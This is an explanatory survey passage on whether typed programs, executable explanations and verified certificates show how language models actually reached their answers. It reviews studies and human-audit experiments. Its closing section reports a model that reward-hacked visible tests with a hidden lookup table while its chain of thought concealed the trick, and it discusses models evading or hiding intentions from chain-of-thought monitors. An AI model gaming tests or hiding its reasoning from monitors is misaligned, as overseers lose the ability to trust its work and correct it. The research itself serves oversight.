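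Results differ between models and tasks. In tests of code generation and mathematics, *RFEval* (2026) often found that an edit changed the position taken in the reasoning without changing the answer. By contrast, *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) tested two audio models by shortening their written reasoning, paraphrasing it or inserting errors, and found that their answers depended strongly on it. Both studies mainly concern reasoning in ordinary language, so they don't show how closely models follow their own formal programs.

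#### When the program comes afterwards

A program written after the answer can't have caused that answer. The program may still accurately describe how the model reached it, just as a person can describe a calculation they did in their head. But the program's validity isn't evidence that the description is accurate, because the answer is already given and the model can generate any derivation that leads to it.

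### Does a well-typed trace certify faithfulness?

Perrier argues that a checked program does show how the model reached its answer. He describes a successful conversion of a chain of thought into a typed proof as a "strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness". The claim has some appeal because a proof is a program under the Curry-Howard correspondence, so a typed trace is both an argument for the answer and a procedure that computes it. It would also be hard for a model to write a long program full of correct intermediate values for a new question without doing most of the calculations.

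But the model may do those calculations to write the program, not to find the answer. Suppose the pencil question and its answer appeared many times in one model's training data. This model recalls 29, then writes a valid derivation that ends in 29 because the prompt asks for a program. A second model, which was not trained on the question, works out 36, then 29, and writes the same six lines as the first.

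The checker's verdict depends only on those lines, so it must be the same for both models. Stricter types, unit rules or a full Lean proof could rule out more bad justifications, but any check that reads only the program will give identical programs the same verdict, regardless of how each was produced.

If we change the 7 in the question to an 8 and the model answers 28, it probably hasn't just recalled a stored answer. But it could still be counting two full boxes and 4 loose pencils while writing a program that multiplies and subtracts.

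Perrier tested faithfulness by comparing the typed programs with chains of thought in ordinary language. In 43% of cases, every operation in the program matched a line in the chain of thought, and in another 38% at least half did. He takes this as evidence that typed programs capture the structure of the computation instead of being rationalisations written afterwards. But GPT-5 wrote both, so they could agree even if both were rationalisations. Perrier also describes these runs as certified, so in the other 19% the program passed the gate even though it differed substantially from the chain of thought.

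Perrier concedes that the traces may not have caused the model's answers. He suggests testing this more directly by applying the same typing method to a model's internal activity, but he doesn't do so. His experiments therefore show that well-typed programs are more often right, but not that they reflect how the model reached its answers.

### Recovering the answer from the explanation alone

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) instead tests whether someone else can reach the answer using only the explanation. The explanation lists operations and variables but must not contain intermediate values or the final answer. For the pencil problem, it might be "multiply the 3 boxes by the 12 pencils in each, then subtract the 7 given away".

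An executor receives these steps without the question. GPT-4o-mini interprets them, and conventional software does the arithmetic and rule matching. Yang calls an explanation trustworthy if the executor reaches the correct answer. The main measure, *execution consistency*, is the share of the model's correct answers that the executor also reaches.

The first experiment used 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations under four prompting methods, and the table shows the average percentages.

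| Benchmark | Model right | Executor right | Execution consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.2 | 92.1 | 98.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.6 | 72.5 | 95.4 |
| CRUXEval (tracing code) | 44.9 | 43.5 | 94.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0 | 61.9 | 85.8 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 67.6 | 49.3 | 68.2 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 24.0 | 10.5 | 38.5 |

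On BBH, a standard chain-of-thought prompt and one that asked for a plan first led to similar accuracy (71.5% and 70.0%), but the executor recovered 95.8% of the right answers with the standard prompt and only 45.7% with the planning prompt. In a second experiment, seven models wrote chains of thought for four of the benchmarks, and execution consistency was above 90% for most combinations of model and benchmark.

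Execution consistency tests whether the explanation is *sufficient* to reach the answer. Yang describes it as an audit of faithfulness, but it does not test how the original model reached that answer. The model that recalled 29 would pass because its derivation is complete.

A faithful explanation can also fail. Someone might answer a HotpotQA question by recalling who directed a film and then where that person was born. "Find the director, then find their birthplace" describes this accurately, but an executor without those facts can't follow it. Yang attributes the low score on HotpotQA to this need for outside facts.

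GPT-4.1-nano answered 65 BBH questions wrongly, but for 16 of them the executor reached the right answer from the model's explanation. Either the executor repaired those explanations, or the model gave answers that its own explanations didn't support, which would mean the explanations didn't determine the answers.

A developer could turn the test into a safeguard by returning the executor's answer instead of the model's. The explanation would then help produce the answer, although the executor's language model could still misread a step. Based on these figures, the change would lower accuracy by about one point on GSM8K and by more than half on HotpotQA.

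### Looking inside the model

*Decodable but Not Faithful* examines whether a model's internal activity connects its explanation to a claim that software can check. The model reads a problem and writes a *rationale* in ordinary language, followed by a short claim in a fixed format. The claim might be that Lean will reject a certain proof, or that a sorting program takes time proportional to n². A verifier supplies the correct label for the claim.

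Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the rationale and trained a simple classifier to predict the verifier's label from the average. They also trained the language model to make this prediction easier by adding the classifier's error to its usual training objective. They then ran increasingly demanding tests of the connection between the hidden states and the label.

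| Test | With the extra training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Can the classifier read Lean's verdict from the rationale? | 100% | 51% without it |
| Does the classifier follow the rationale when it conflicts with the proof? | 100% | 50–52% for controls |
| Does replacing the rationale's hidden states change the claim? | 73–89% | 31% without it |
| Does the written explanation give the right running time? | About 18% | 33% by chance |

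The first row measures *decodability*, which means that the information is present in the hidden states, though the model may never use it. The result was similar in a harder case, where the model read commentary on the board game Go. The classifier sorted positions into ten bands by the chance of winning and chose the correct band 81.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model without the extra training.

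The next row tests *counterfactual following*. The researchers paired a correct proof with a rationale explaining why a different, faulty proof fails. A classifier applied to the rationale predicted that Lean would reject the proof, while one applied to the proof predicted that Lean would accept it. So each classifier's prediction depended on the text it was given. The result also shows that a rationale's hidden states can clearly encode the wrong verdict on the proof paired with it.

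Replacing the hidden states tests the rationale's *causal influence* on the claim. In a small artificial task, the researchers inserted hidden states from another example's rationale into the model's first layer, and the claim usually changed to match. In a harder version, a model without the extra training made the right claim every time, although the classifier could predict the label from its rationale only 4.7% of the time. That model had apparently learned to get the claim from the problem without using its rationale.

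The last row comes from a task about code, where the extra training also made the labels almost perfectly decodable (98.6%). Given a program that sorts a list by repeatedly selecting the smallest item, the model correctly classified its running time as proportional to n², but the model's prose described a program that adds up a list in time proportional to n. A program that checked only the structured claim would have accepted it.

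The researchers had trained this model on code paired with mismatched explanations, so its bad prose is unsurprising. The more informative finding is that increasing the weight of the extra objective up to 10,000 times didn't improve the prose. That objective affects the hidden states but doesn't directly reward the words the model writes. The researchers use "unfaithful" to mean only that the prose and the claim describe different algorithms, and they don't establish what caused the claim. All the models were very small, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

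The paper also describes a way to make a claim depend on the explanation. In a variant for Go, the explanation can use information from the board, but the claim can use only the explanation. The claim can still use board information that the explanation's words don't state, because the hidden states for its tokens have already taken in information from the board. Yang prevents this by giving only the written text to a separate executor.

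### What a reviewer can find out

A reviewer can use the pencil program to see which quantities the answer depends on, where they came from and how the result would change if one of them changed. The program also shows how the system produced its answer if software ran the program to get it. If the model wrote the answer separately, the program shows only one possible way to reach it.

The program doesn't record which other programs the model considered, whether it reached the answer before writing the program, or whether it would use the same method next time. In the lending example, each refusal follows correctly from the applicant's income, so a reviewer who reads the refusals one at a time will find nothing wrong. The bias appears only if someone applies the rule to accepted applicants and finds that many had low incomes too. Checkable programs make this comparison easier because software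 can rerun the same rule on thousands of cases.

#### Can people read formal specifications?

An audit also depends on the reviewer's ability to read the program. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) tested this with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants read rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid and judged whether every plan that followed the rules would win. The rules were written in a temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "always stay away from the opponent" and "eventually reach the flag".

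Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve, and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but presenting the rules as indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference.

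The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications. None had tested the claim with people other than its authors. Untrained reviewers could therefore confidently approve a faulty specification, which is the most harmful way for an audit to fail.

#### Following a calculation step by step

People do much better with short arithmetic explanations. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students review solutions to GSM8K problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, and had to judge whether each was correct and locate any error. One format showed pseudo-code that students could step through while watching the variables change.

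| Format | Correct judgements (%) | Wrong step located (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats led to significantly more correct judgements than plain text, but their scores didn't differ significantly from each other. The benefit may therefore come from highlighting, a summary of the question and control over the steps, rather than from writing the reasoning as code. The time taken didn't differ significantly between any two formats.

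Locating the error is the more useful measure, because nine of the ten solutions contained one. A student who rejected every solution would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than the average in any group. The paper reports identical test statistics for judgements, error location and time, so some are probably misprints.

Some of the inserted errors were wrong calculations, which a checker can catch without a person. Others were missing steps or values that didn't match the question, which an audit has to cover. *When the Chain Breaks* proposes dividing the work this way. Its interface presents automatic verdicts as suggestions with supporting evidence and sends ambiguous or probably wrong steps to a person. The evaluation included interviews with 16 users.

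#### Translating certificates for the reader

Another option is to explain the certificate in ordinary language. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a system that does this for financial compliance. A certificate might list the steps by which a transaction can reach a forbidden state. One small neural network turns the certificate into English, and another tries to reconstruct the certificate from the English alone. Software then compares the reconstruction with the original.

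An explanation counts as sound if the reconstruction contains no fact that is missing from the original. On 420 test certificates, the small system scored 90.0%, while the best of 16 pairs of large language models scored 76.1%. The comparison favours the small system because it could try up to 37 ways of generating an explanation and use the reconstruction check to help choose among them. When limited to one way, it scored 61.7%. The full system scored 82.4% on phrasings left out of training.

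A sound explanation can also be incomplete. "There are 29 pencils left" contains no false statement about the pencil program, but it leaves out the entire argument. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore measure completeness separately.

They report that staff who manage the workflows found the explanations comprehensible, but they leave a formal reader study to future work. Until someone tests this, a reader who can't understand the certificate has to trust the translation. At the main error rate, one explanation in ten would fail the round-trip check, even though its certificate might be valid. Most of the failures had only one wrong fact, which a reader could easily miss.

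### Comparison with monitoring a chain of thought

Instead of checking a program, a person or a second model can monitor the ordinary-language chain of thought for signs that the model is doing something wrong. The chain of thought may include the model's reasons for choosing a method, which a program lacks. For example, a program might return 29 for one particular set of inputs without explaining why, but the chain of thought might mention that the tests use only those inputs.

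The evidence is mixed on how far monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning. In research that Perrier cites, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) report that reasoning models don't always disclose what influenced their answers. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) report that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires a chain of thought. Monitoring may therefore work best on problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and worst on those it can answer from memory or in one step.

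*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example in which the program revealed more than the chain of thought. A small model learned to write code through reinforcement learning and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It often wrote a lookup table of the expected outputs for those tests. Its chain of thought contained only generic remarks about debugging, so a monitor reading only that could have missed the trick. The table was visible in the code, and hidden tests with different inputs also exposed it.

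The researchers then tried three training methods meant to make the chain of thought more faithful. The model mentioned the lookup table more often, but didn't necessarily stop using one.

If a model wrote only typed steps instead of a chain of thought, a monitor would have much less to examine. The pencil language, for example, has no way to express "the tests only check these values". CRANE and VeryTrace both start from ordinary reasoning, which an auditor can compare with the program. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but even when the reasoning and the program match, both can leave out what influenced the model.

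Training can weaken either source of evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) warn that using a monitor's verdict in training risks teaching models to hide their intentions. Similarly, a model rewarded whenever a reviewer approves its program could learn to write programs that reviewers approve, whether or not those programs reflect how it reached its answers.
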